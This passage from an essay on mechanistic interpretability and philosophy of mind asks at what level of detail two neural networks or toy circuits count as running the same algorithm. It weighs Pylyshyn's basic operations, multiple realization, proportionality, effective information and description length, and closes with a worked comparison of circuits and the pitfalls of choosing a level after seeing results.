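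This maps the levels but gives no reason to prefer one. The levels also can't all be ranked from fine to coarse. For example, one rule ignores how a program groups a sequence of steps, and another ignores steps that do nothing. Each rule merges programs that the other keeps separate, so neither level is more detailed.

Yanofsky also asks at which levels a computer could always decide whether two programs are the same. It can do so at the levels produced by those two rules, by rewriting both programs in a standard form and comparing them. He thinks this decision is no longer always possible once the rules say when two loops are interchangeable. A definition of sameness can therefore be precise even if nobody has a general method for checking whether two programs satisfy it.

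### Basic operations as the proper grain

David Marr's *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels of explanation in cognitive science. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers its representations and steps, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. Mergesort and insertion sort match at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. Mergesort done by hand and mergesort run on a laptop differ only at the implementational level.

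However, Marr's algorithmic level includes descriptions at many levels of detail. Geiger and colleagues use the example of stochastic gradient descent, a method for training networks. Adam is a more specific version with its own rule for updating the weights, and Adam with a particular learning rate is more specific still, but all three descriptions are algorithmic.

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn tried to find a principled level of detail for comparing algorithms. On his view, every cognitive system has a functional architecture, a set of basic operations from which it builds its procedures. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also go through the same steps, made of the same basic operations. A description should therefore list the basic operations but not explain how each one works.

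The main test is how the use of time and other resources changes from one input to another. Suppose that comparing two items is a basic operation and that it always takes the same time. For eight items, the number of comparisons is:

| Starting order | Insertion sort | Mergesort |
|---|---|---|
| Already sorted | 7 | 12 |
| Reversed | 28 | 12 |

Here insertion sort compares each new item with the largest already-sorted item first. Only insertion sort takes four times as long on the reversed list, so we don't need to know how fast either system is.

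The test works only if we have the right basic operations. Someone sorting a short stack of papers might see at a glance where the next one belongs. If that counts as one operation, insertion sort takes seven steps whatever the starting order, so its timing pattern changes. The two versions of Euclid's algorithm differ greatly if division is a basic operation, but not if the system has to divide by repeated subtraction.

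Pylyshyn therefore needed separate evidence of which operations are basic. He proposed that a person's beliefs and goals can change which procedure the person follows, but not how the basic operations work. So if an operation changes when people are told something new, and the change depends on what they now believe, the operation isn't basic.

Even so, several procedures can fit the same response times. *Cognitive Architectures* discusses an experiment in which Saul Sternberg asked people whether a digit was on a list they had just memorized. Response times rose linearly with the length of the list, as they would if people checked one item after another. But checking all the items at once would produce the same pattern if each check slowed down as the list grew.

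*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* raises the more basic objection that neither timing nor people's reports of their own thinking can favour one computational model over another unless the model's states correspond to types of brain state. Psychologists would then have to study procedures and brains together. Neural network researchers are better placed, since they can overwrite an internal state and see whether the predicted effect follows.

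### What are the basic operations of a transformer?

There are at least three candidates, and they give different answers about small and large models:

| Candidate for the basic operations | Do a small and a large transformer share them? |
|---|---|
| Adding and multiplying single numbers | Yes, but so do networks of almost any design |
| Operations on a whole layer, such as attention | Usually the same kinds, in different numbers and sizes |
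| What particular heads have learned, such as detecting a repeated name | Sometimes |

Pylyshyn's criterion seems to favour the whole-layer operations. The closest equivalent of a belief or goal in a transformer is something that training or the prompt can change. Neither training nor the prompt can change the fact that a layer contains attention. A head that detects repeated names learns to do so during training, so on this reading it is a learned subroutine.

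GPT-2 small and medium then have the same kinds of basic operations, but to be strongly equivalent they would also have to combine them in the same way, and the medium model has many more heads. If every step has to match, models of different sizes will almost never be strongly equivalent. We could allow several heads in one model to match a single head in the other, but then we have to choose which heads to group, and the architecture no longer determines the level of detail.

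The criterion is more useful when the architectures support different operations. For example, standard attention can multiply while constant attention can only add, so there is a principled reason to expect them to learn different algorithms for modular addition. But a network need not use every operation available to it, and one with standard attention still learned the pizza algorithm.

A machine's basic operations also affect which algorithms are convenient. Attention can compare one item with all the others at once. In principle, a transformer could sort a list by counting, for each item, how many others are smaller, and using that count as the item's position. This method takes few layers and resembles neither mergesort nor insertion sort. A researcher who tested only those two would be using high-level models designed for a machine that makes one comparison at a time.

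Pylyshyn's timing test can't be applied directly, because a standard transformer performs the same number of operations on every input of the same length. We could instead use the layer at which the network reaches an intermediate result. This layer seemed to vary with the input when GPT-2 added three numbers. For each intermediate result, we could rank the inputs by how late the network reaches it and check whether a small and a large model produce the same ranking. We then wouldn't have to decide how many layers of one model equal a layer of the other.

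### Describing both sides at the same grain

Philosophers of mind have a similar dispute about multiple realization, the idea that different physical states can produce the same mental state. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits Hilary Putnam with the first argument of this kind, in 1967. He claimed that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry or in pain, but are unlikely to share one kind of brain state. Mammals have a cortex, and reptiles don't. If he is right, pain can't be identical to any single type of brain state. Many philosophers also concluded that psychologists could learn little from studying the brain.

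In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997, with a longer version in 1999), Bechtel and Mundale reply that Putnam's argument mixes two levels of detail. Putnam describes hunger so coarsely that a human and an octopus can share it, but describes brains so finely that no two species match. With a finer description of hunger, the two animals' mental states would differ too, because they look for different foods in different ways, and with a coarser description of the brain, many species would share the same areas. Bechtel and Mundale conclude that the mind and the brain should be described at the same level of detail.

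They support this with the way neuroscientists work. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann compared 55 species and gave corresponding brain areas the same numbers. Later researchers mapped 32 visual areas in macaque monkeys, assuming that human vision is organized similarly. Brain-imaging studies often average scans from many people, which would cancel out most of the signal if different people used unrelated areas for the same task.

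Aizawa (2009), in *Neuroscience and multiple realization*, disputes the claim that brain mapping undermines multiple realization. One reason to doubt this claim is that finding the same area in two brains shows where something happens, but not that it happens in the same way. Similarly, finding a name-mover head in two language models doesn't show that both heads choose a name by the same computation.

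The rule about grain explains some cases where one task seems to have several algorithms. The Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition look like two ways of doing exactly the same thing if we describe the task only by its answers but the networks by their internal variables. A finer description of the behaviour includes the score a network gives each possible answer, and these scores also differ between the two algorithms.

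But matching the level of detail doesn't always remove the difference. P and R give the same answer to all sixteen inputs, and a single-bit output has no finer description. Timing could tell them apart, since P takes two steps if its first two gates work in parallel, while R takes three. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer changes neither the outputs nor the number of steps, so no finer description of the behaviour can reveal it.

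In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue that two systems are multiple realizations of a function only if the physical differences between them affect how they perform it. Shapiro had earlier used the example of corkscrews. A red one and a blue one work in the same way, but one with levers works differently from one that you just pull. By this standard, reordering a hidden layer is like changing a corkscrew's colour. The difference between P and R is more like the difference between the two mechanisms, because P and R combine the inputs in a different order and respond differently when we overwrite an intermediate value.

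Polger and Shapiro's standard removes many trivial differences, but we still have to decide what counts as a different way of performing a function. Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett have argued that normal colour vision has multiple realizations because people's eyes contain slightly different versions of the light-sensitive pigments. These differences also slightly change which mixtures of red and green light match a given yellow. People share one kind of colour vision and one kind of pigment at a coarse grain, but differ in both at a fine grain. Both descriptions satisfy the standard, so it doesn't determine which one to use.

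It is also unclear what "the same grain" means when the two sides have different units. *What is "the grain problem"?* accepts that vision, colour vision and normal three-colour vision form a series from coarse to fine, but questions whether the biological side has a matching series. It is equally unclear whether "copies the other name" is as coarse as "an attention head" or "a layer". Bechtel and Mundale themselves say that the appropriate grain depends on the purpose of the comparison.

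### One privileged level or several

A realist about levels believes that there is one right level of description for deciding whether two systems run the same algorithm, regardless of why they are being compared. Pylyshyn's account of basic operations is the clearest proposal of this kind. A pluralist believes that several levels are legitimate and that the choice between them depends on the purpose of the comparison, as Blass and colleagues argue.

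A pluralist can still accept that a network's behaviour under intervention determines whether a given model fits it. Someone who picks a level to save memory can still be wrong about how much memory a program uses. The two sides disagree about whether anything besides our purposes makes one level better than the rest.

The realist would gain support if tests that don't assume a particular level kept identifying the same one. For example, causal models might fit networks well up to a certain level of detail and much worse beyond it, with the drop at the same level across tasks and families of networks. Networks that match at that level should also do poorly on the same inputs, make similar mistakes and respond similarly when we damage corresponding parts.

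Pluralism would gain support if different details kept dividing the same networks in different ways. Results on indirect object identification are weak evidence of this. The GPT-2 and Pythia models fall into different groups depending on whether they are sorted by which name the negative heads suppress or by which heads detect the repeated name. But the results cover only a few models and one task, and a realist could reply that one or both details are irrelevant to which algorithm a network runs, as colour is to how a corkscrew works.

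The work on modular addition initially looked better for the realist, because two separate measures agreed on a fairly sharp division between the clock and pizza algorithms. But when later researchers examined the same kinds of network, the division seemed to depend on what one measures.

A larger experiment could train many networks of one architecture from different random starting weights and use interventions at several levels of detail to sort them into groups. If each finer level mostly reproduced the previous level's groups, and independent measures such as errors on new inputs matched those groups, a realist would have a good candidate for the privileged level. If each choice of variables produced different groups, and each grouping predicted something the others did not, the results would favour the pluralist.

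## How should the level be chosen?

The dispute over privileged levels is still open, but researchers have to pick a level to compare two networks. Five criteria can help them choose, but all five require them to first say what the comparison is for. Two of the criteria can also lead back to models that contain little more than the answer.

### Predicting new behaviour

Geiger and colleagues point out that we rarely want to explain only the behaviour we have already seen. We have usually tested a small sample of inputs, and we may want to know what the network will do on others or after further training. On this view, a good level has variables that help us predict behaviour in these new cases.

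They imagine a child who passes the hierarchical equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child runs P, she should also pass when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. Her second check then compares arrows, and the rest of P stays the same. The trivial model gives no reason to expect her to pass with arrows, because it contains only the answers for shapes and faces.

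In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the variables inside a network help with prediction. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B Instruct on five tasks, including indirect object identification and the price check that Wu and colleagues studied in Alpaca. For each task, they took a high-level model from earlier research and used familiar inputs to locate its variables in the network. They then changed details that should not matter, such as the currency of the prices or the language of the names, and tried to predict which answers the network would get wrong.

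Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, copies a variable's value from a new input into runs on familiar inputs that the network answered correctly. Suppose a new question gives its prices in lira. If the network has computed how the price compares with the bounds, copying the result into a question about dollars should change the answer as the high-level model predicts. If the answer doesn't change that way, the network probably failed to compute the variable, and its answer about the lira price is suspect.

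Two other methods did not use the mechanism. One used the network's confidence, which is the probability it gave to its own answer. The other was a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the hidden values at the end of the prompt. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Where a method had several versions, the table shows the best score.

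| Test inputs | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price check, familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Price check, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Indirect object, new language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |

The probe did best of the three on familiar price questions but little better than guessing when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 altered test sets and raised the average score by about 14 percent over earlier methods.

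This is good evidence that causal variables help with prediction, but it doesn't show which level predicts best, because each task had only one high-level model. The closest comparison comes from exam questions in 57 subjects, where the high-level model captured little beyond the multiple-choice format. On familiar questions of this kind, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below the network's own confidence at 0.810. The coarse model may be the reason, but the task was also different.

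Some variables in early layers had a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) but predicted the network's errors poorly, probably because the network computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that if two candidates for a variable have similar IIA, we should prefer the one that predicts errors better. Researchers could use the same rule to choose between levels of detail.

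Geiger and colleagues want a description compact enough to apply to cases nobody has tried. One objection is that nothing predicts a network's behaviour better than the network itself, so if prediction were all that mattered, we would always choose the finest level and run the network. But we learn nothing about a second network by running the first. Geiger and colleagues also accept that predicting the effects of further training requires knowing how the network learns, which a causal model of its present state doesn't include.

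### As much detail as the effect needs

According to a principle that philosophers of causation call proportionality, a cause should contain neither too much nor too little detail for its effect. *Proportionality* (2021) traces the principle to a 1992 paper by Stephen Yablo and repeats his example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. If we say the scarlet colour made her peck, we leave out that any other shade of red would have had the same effect, so "red" is the better description of the cause.

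Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* turns this into a test. One possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened with the first but without the second. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson target. A proportional cause screens off every more detailed version of itself and is not screened off by any less detailed version.

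James Woodward adapted the principle to variables, and in a comment on Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* he links it to the choice of "level" or "grain". *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes Woodward's earlier version as requiring that the equation relating cause to effect cover all the relevant situations correctly, and that different values of the cause produce different effects.

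These conditions favour P over a description of single neurons. In the hand-built network, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) of H1 and H2 have the same effect on the answer, so we should merge them into B1 = 0. But P also breaks the last condition, because the answer is yes whether B1 and B2 are both 1 or both 0. If we merge those cases too, we get a single variable that records whether the two checks agree, which is the same as the answer.

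*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) makes this objection more generally, arguing that the principle can recommend explanations so high-level that they are almost empty. Sophie would also have pecked if someone had offered her food, tickled her chin or stimulated her brain with electricity. The principle therefore implies, though nobody believes it, that "a red target, or food, or a tickle, or a shock" is a better explanation than "a red target".

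Yablo has suggested one reply, which is to weigh proportionality against how natural a property is, since the things on the list that make Sophie peck have nothing else in common. Another reply is to describe the effect more fully, because proportionality gives useful advice only after we have fixed the effect. A variable for whether the checks agree is enough to explain the answer in ordinary runs. But if we also want to explain what happens when someone holds B2 at 1, we need B1 as a separate variable, because the answer then equals B1.

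In his later work, Woodward drops the condition that different values of a variable must have different effects. He holds that proportionality permits coarse variables but doesn't require them. On this view, the most detailed description always does at least as well as any other. Woodward replies that explanations in terms of fundamental physics are never available in practice, but this doesn't help with neural networks, because anyone with the weights has the complete low-level description.

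In *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, Gebharter (2023) adopts a common standard that has the same problem. On this standard, one generalization explains more than another if we can use it to answer a wider range of questions about what would happen if things were different. We can use P to answer every such question that we can answer with the single-check model, and more, so the standard would never give us a reason to prefer the coarser model.

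Woodward (2018) also introduces conditional irrelevance, the idea that once we know the value of a high-level variable, the details beneath it make no further difference to the effect. For example, once we know that B1 is 0, it doesn't matter whether H1 or H2 is active. We can use this idea to identify which details are safe to drop, but not to decide how many of them to drop.

Proportionality also can't rank two levels when neither is a more detailed version of the other. For example, a model can specify which name the negative heads suppress without specifying which heads detect the repeated name, and vice versa. Yablo warns against a stricter test in which a cause must screen off every rival and no rival may screen it off. If each comparison were a coin toss, the chance that no candidate passes would be 56 percent with two candidates and 82 percent with three.

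In such cases, we could use stability, which *Causation in biology* (2010) lists separately from proportionality. A causal relationship is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. Counterfactual simulation tests something similar by copying one variable into many different backgrounds, so we could prefer the level of detail that passes this test more often.

### The most informative level

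In 2013, Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed choosing a level by calculating its effective information. To do this, we put a system into each of its possible states equally often and measure how much its state tells us about what happens next:

effective information = uncertainty about the next state − average uncertainty once we know the current state.

If a coarse description scores higher than a fine one, Hoel calls this causal emergence.

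For example, take a system with four states. From any of the first three, it moves to one of those three at random, and from the fourth it never moves. If each current state is equally likely, so is each next state, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the current state leaves 1.19 bits on average, so the effective information is 0.81 bits. If we merge the first three states into one, the system has two states and always stays where it is. Its effective information rises to 1 bit because the merge removes the random movement.

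However, the improvement comes entirely from changing how often we try each state. Trying all four states equally often puts the system in the merged state three quarters of the time, while the second calculation puts it there half the time. With the original frequencies, the coarse description also scores 0.81 bits. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee also objected in 2022 that the macro variables this method recommends can make interventions ambiguous, as with T's count of "3 or more".

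A defender could reasonably reply that someone who sees only the two coarse states would naturally try each half the time. But the two scores then come from different experiments, and it is unclear why the level with the higher score should be the better one.

A circuit without randomness has no noise for the measure to remove. In P, the four inputs together, the pair of checks, and a variable for whether the checks agree each give 1 bit about the answer, so they tie. We could divide each score by the maximum possible for a variable with that many states, which is 4 bits for the inputs, 2 for the checks and 1 for agreement. The scores become 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the variable that contains only the answer again scores highest.

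*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* reports tests of over thirty related measures on ten systems built with known high-level descriptions, from a simulated gas to a small transformer. The researchers checked whether the measures could tell the correct descriptions from deliberately broken ones. Information bottleneck measures give better scores to descriptions that discard everything except what is relevant to the outcome. Even correct descriptions scored poorly on them, because these measures were too sensitive to statistical details unrelated to cause and effect. Hoel's measure is different, but it also changes with the frequencies of the states.

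### Short descriptions that fit

Another approach, minimum description length, is to choose the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to write down the model and list the cases it gets wrong. Extra detail is worth including only if describing it takes fewer bits than listing the errors it removes.

The network W follows P but has a shortcut that forces a yes when both pairs match, and 32 of its 256 swaps of B1 fail. Specifying which 32 takes about 135 bits. We can instead add the shortcut to the model with four more logic gates. If we use 4 bits for each gate's type and 4 for each of its two inputs, the four gates take 48 bits, so the more detailed model is better.

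That conclusion depends on how many swaps we tried. If we had tried only 64, and 8 had failed, listing the failures would take about 32 bits, and P with its exceptions would be shorter than the model with the shortcut. More data can reasonably justify more detail, but two research groups could choose different levels for the same network just because one ran more tests.

The result also depends on the language we use for the model. If the language has a gate that checks whether four inputs contain an even number of ones, that one gate solves the whole task. Translating between two languages adds a fixed number of bits, which matters less as the data grow but can be larger than the description of an algorithm as small as P. It seems best to choose a language whose basic operations are similar to those of the network.

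Unlike proportionality, this approach can discard details that make a difference. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* asks whether Woodward's principle ever recommends such lossy compression, which ignores some differences in the effect because they seem insignificant. Pîslar and colleagues similarly accept a few failed swaps so that a simple model can cover more inputs.

Geiger and colleagues describe a case where a network follows P almost perfectly but treats one pair of different objects as the same. A model that includes this mistake would fit the network exactly, but they suggest that P could still be the better explanation, because it is simpler and because a larger system might correct the wrong answer. In that case, P would predict the network's later behaviour better than the model that fits it now.

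In the tests on simulated systems, measures that reward compression could not reliably distinguish correct descriptions from broken ones. We should therefore compare the lengths of models only after they have passed tests with interventions. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* leaves the choice between several valid levels to future work.

### Where to compare two networks

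For networks of different sizes, Sun and Toneva suggest using the least compressed circuit with room for both high-level models. This rule only determines where to measure the distance between two models that we have already chosen.

The toy architecture shows why spare room is a problem. With two hidden bits and only one alignment allowed, P and Q have a compression of 0 and a distance of 0.5. If we add a third hidden bit that neither model uses, two implementations of P can differ in a third of their hidden values. That is as far apart as P and Q, whose distance falls to a third because their spare bits can match. With only one hidden bit, neither model would fit, so the rule selects the architecture with two.

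Sun and Toneva call the rule an intuition, but their upper bound on the distance between interpretations supports it. They also prove a lower bound:

distance between interpretations ≥ (distance between representations − slack) / (L + 1).

The slack covers differences in the networks' outputs and errors in extracting the representations. L is the most that a representation can change per unit of change in the circuit. Very different representations therefore show that two algorithms differ, but only if L is small.

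To apply the rule, we need to know how widely the implementations of each model can vary, which is hard to find out for a large network and harder if we don't know its algorithm. We could sample some implementations, as Sun and Toneva do for Congruity, but a sample can miss the most distant pair and make compression look too low. We also can't use the rule to choose which two high-level models to compare, so we first have to choose them using one of the other criteria.

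### A procedure for choosing

The procedure below combines these ideas. It is not an established protocol, and no known study has tested it as a whole.

1. Name the prediction that should carry over from one network to the other.
2. List the rival algorithms for which that prediction would fail.
3. Take the coarsest family of high-level models that separates the rivals. If there are several such families and none is coarser than the others, use them all.
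4. Fix the alignment class, the range of inputs and the error tolerance before running any tests.
5. Test both networks, along with a network with random weights and a network that runs one of the rivals.
6. Report the finest level at which the two networks agree and the coarsest level at which they part.
7. Check the prediction on new cases.

The first step specifies the definite effect that proportionality requires. The third keeps the model short but not trivial, and the last checks that the chosen variables predict something. If the networks differ in size, Sun and Toneva's rule can help decide where to measure the distance between them.

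The tests should also overwrite the parts of the network that the alignment leaves out. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* reports six experiments with a hidden fault. IIA detected the fault in two of them, while a new measure that also disturbs the left-out parts detected it in all six. For example, P has no variable for W's shortcut, and switching the shortcut on when only one pair matches changes W's answer from a correct "no" to "yes".

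The number of tests needed depends mainly on how rare the failures are. The same researchers compiled a ranking program into transformers of different sizes and tested a description that was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. As the lists grew longer, the first item was less often the smallest, and the number of interventions needed to detect the mistake rose in proportion. If a description fails on 1 percent of random interventions, about 300 interventions give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

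### P and R, worked through

Suppose we have studied P and found that its answer always reverses if the comparison of A1 and A2 gives the wrong result. We want to know whether the same is true of R, the circuit that takes its inputs one after another.

The alternatives to P are Q and the counting circuit T, which solve the task without comparing A1 and A2. The trivial model can't distinguish them from P, so the coarsest useful family has one intermediate variable with two values. That variable could be, for example, whether A1 equals A2, whether A1 equals A3, or whether the number of ones is even. We allow only alignments that group variables, and we use all sixteen inputs and tolerate no failures.

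Q and T serve as the networks that run a rival algorithm. A random network would add little here, because we can check every grouping by hand. It is much more useful when a computer searches for the alignment, since a complicated enough map can align almost any algorithm with a random network.

For the new cases, we let the objects in one pair take a third value, 2, and read each XNOR gate as a test of whether its two inputs are equal. There are then 36 possible inputs. The table shows the best IIA for each comparison, and how many of the 36 answers are right when the third value appears in that pair:

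| Circuit | IIA, A1 = A2 | Right answers, new value in first pair | IIA, A3 = A4 | Right answers, new value in second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 36 | 1.00 | 36 |
| R | 1.00 | 36 | 0.50 | 26 |
| Q | 0.50 | 26 | 0.50 | 26 |
| T | 0.50 | 28 | 0.50 | 28 |

P and R both compare A1 with A2 and still work when those objects take the new value. Forcing that comparison to give the wrong result reverses the answer on all 36 inputs in both circuits. So for this question, P and R run the same algorithm, while Q and T do not.

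If we ask the same question about A3 and A4, the answer changes, because P has a variable for that comparison and R doesn't. R instead compares the result of its first check with A3, which makes sense only if A3 is a bit. For example, if all four objects are 2, both pairs match and the output should be yes. But R's first check gives 1, comparing 1 with A3 gives 0, and comparing 0 with A4 gives 0, so R outputs no. The child in the earlier example would have the same trouble with arrows if she used R instead of P.

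The finest level at which P and R agree has one variable, which records whether A1 equals A2. P's two checks depend only on whether each pair matches, and R's variables depend only on whether the first pair matches and on A3. The only information they share is whether the first pair matches. The coarsest level at which P and R differ also has one variable, which records whether A3 equals A4, so reporting only the number of variables would be misleading.

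The report should also state the alignment class. If the class included the translation that turns R into P, R would pass the test for A3 and A4 as well, but it would still get 10 of the 36 new inputs wrong. The narrower class is therefore better for this prediction.

### When the choice of level goes wrong

A researcher can pick the level after seeing the results. Suppose someone tests P and Q on the six one-variable models that fit at least one of the four circuits. Four of these models fit only one of the two, one fits neither, and one, which records whether the number of ones is even, fits both. The researcher could report only that last model and claim that P and Q run the same algorithm. With noisy scores, trying many levels can also produce a match by luck. If each of ten independent tests has a 5 percent chance of passing a network that should fail, the chance of at least one false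 match is about 40 percent.

It is a warning sign when a researcher reports only one level, without connecting it to a prediction or mentioning the other levels they tried. Another is a tolerance set just above the measured error, such as 13 percent for W, which fails 12.5 percent of its swaps. Testing new cases can also expose a poorly chosen level. When the first pair takes the third value, for example, P gets all 36 inputs right and Q gets only 26.

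Fixing the level in advance doesn't help if it is too coarse to exclude any rival algorithm. Suppose the researcher had planned from the start to test only whether P and T both fit the model for an even number of ones. Both would score 1.00, but so would Q, so the researcher couldn't tell from the result which objects the networks compare. If the report includes a network that runs a rival algorithm, readers can easily see the problem because that network passes too. Otherwise, readers can look for a network that solves the task but would fail the test. If they can't find one, the test has shown only that the two networks give the same answers.
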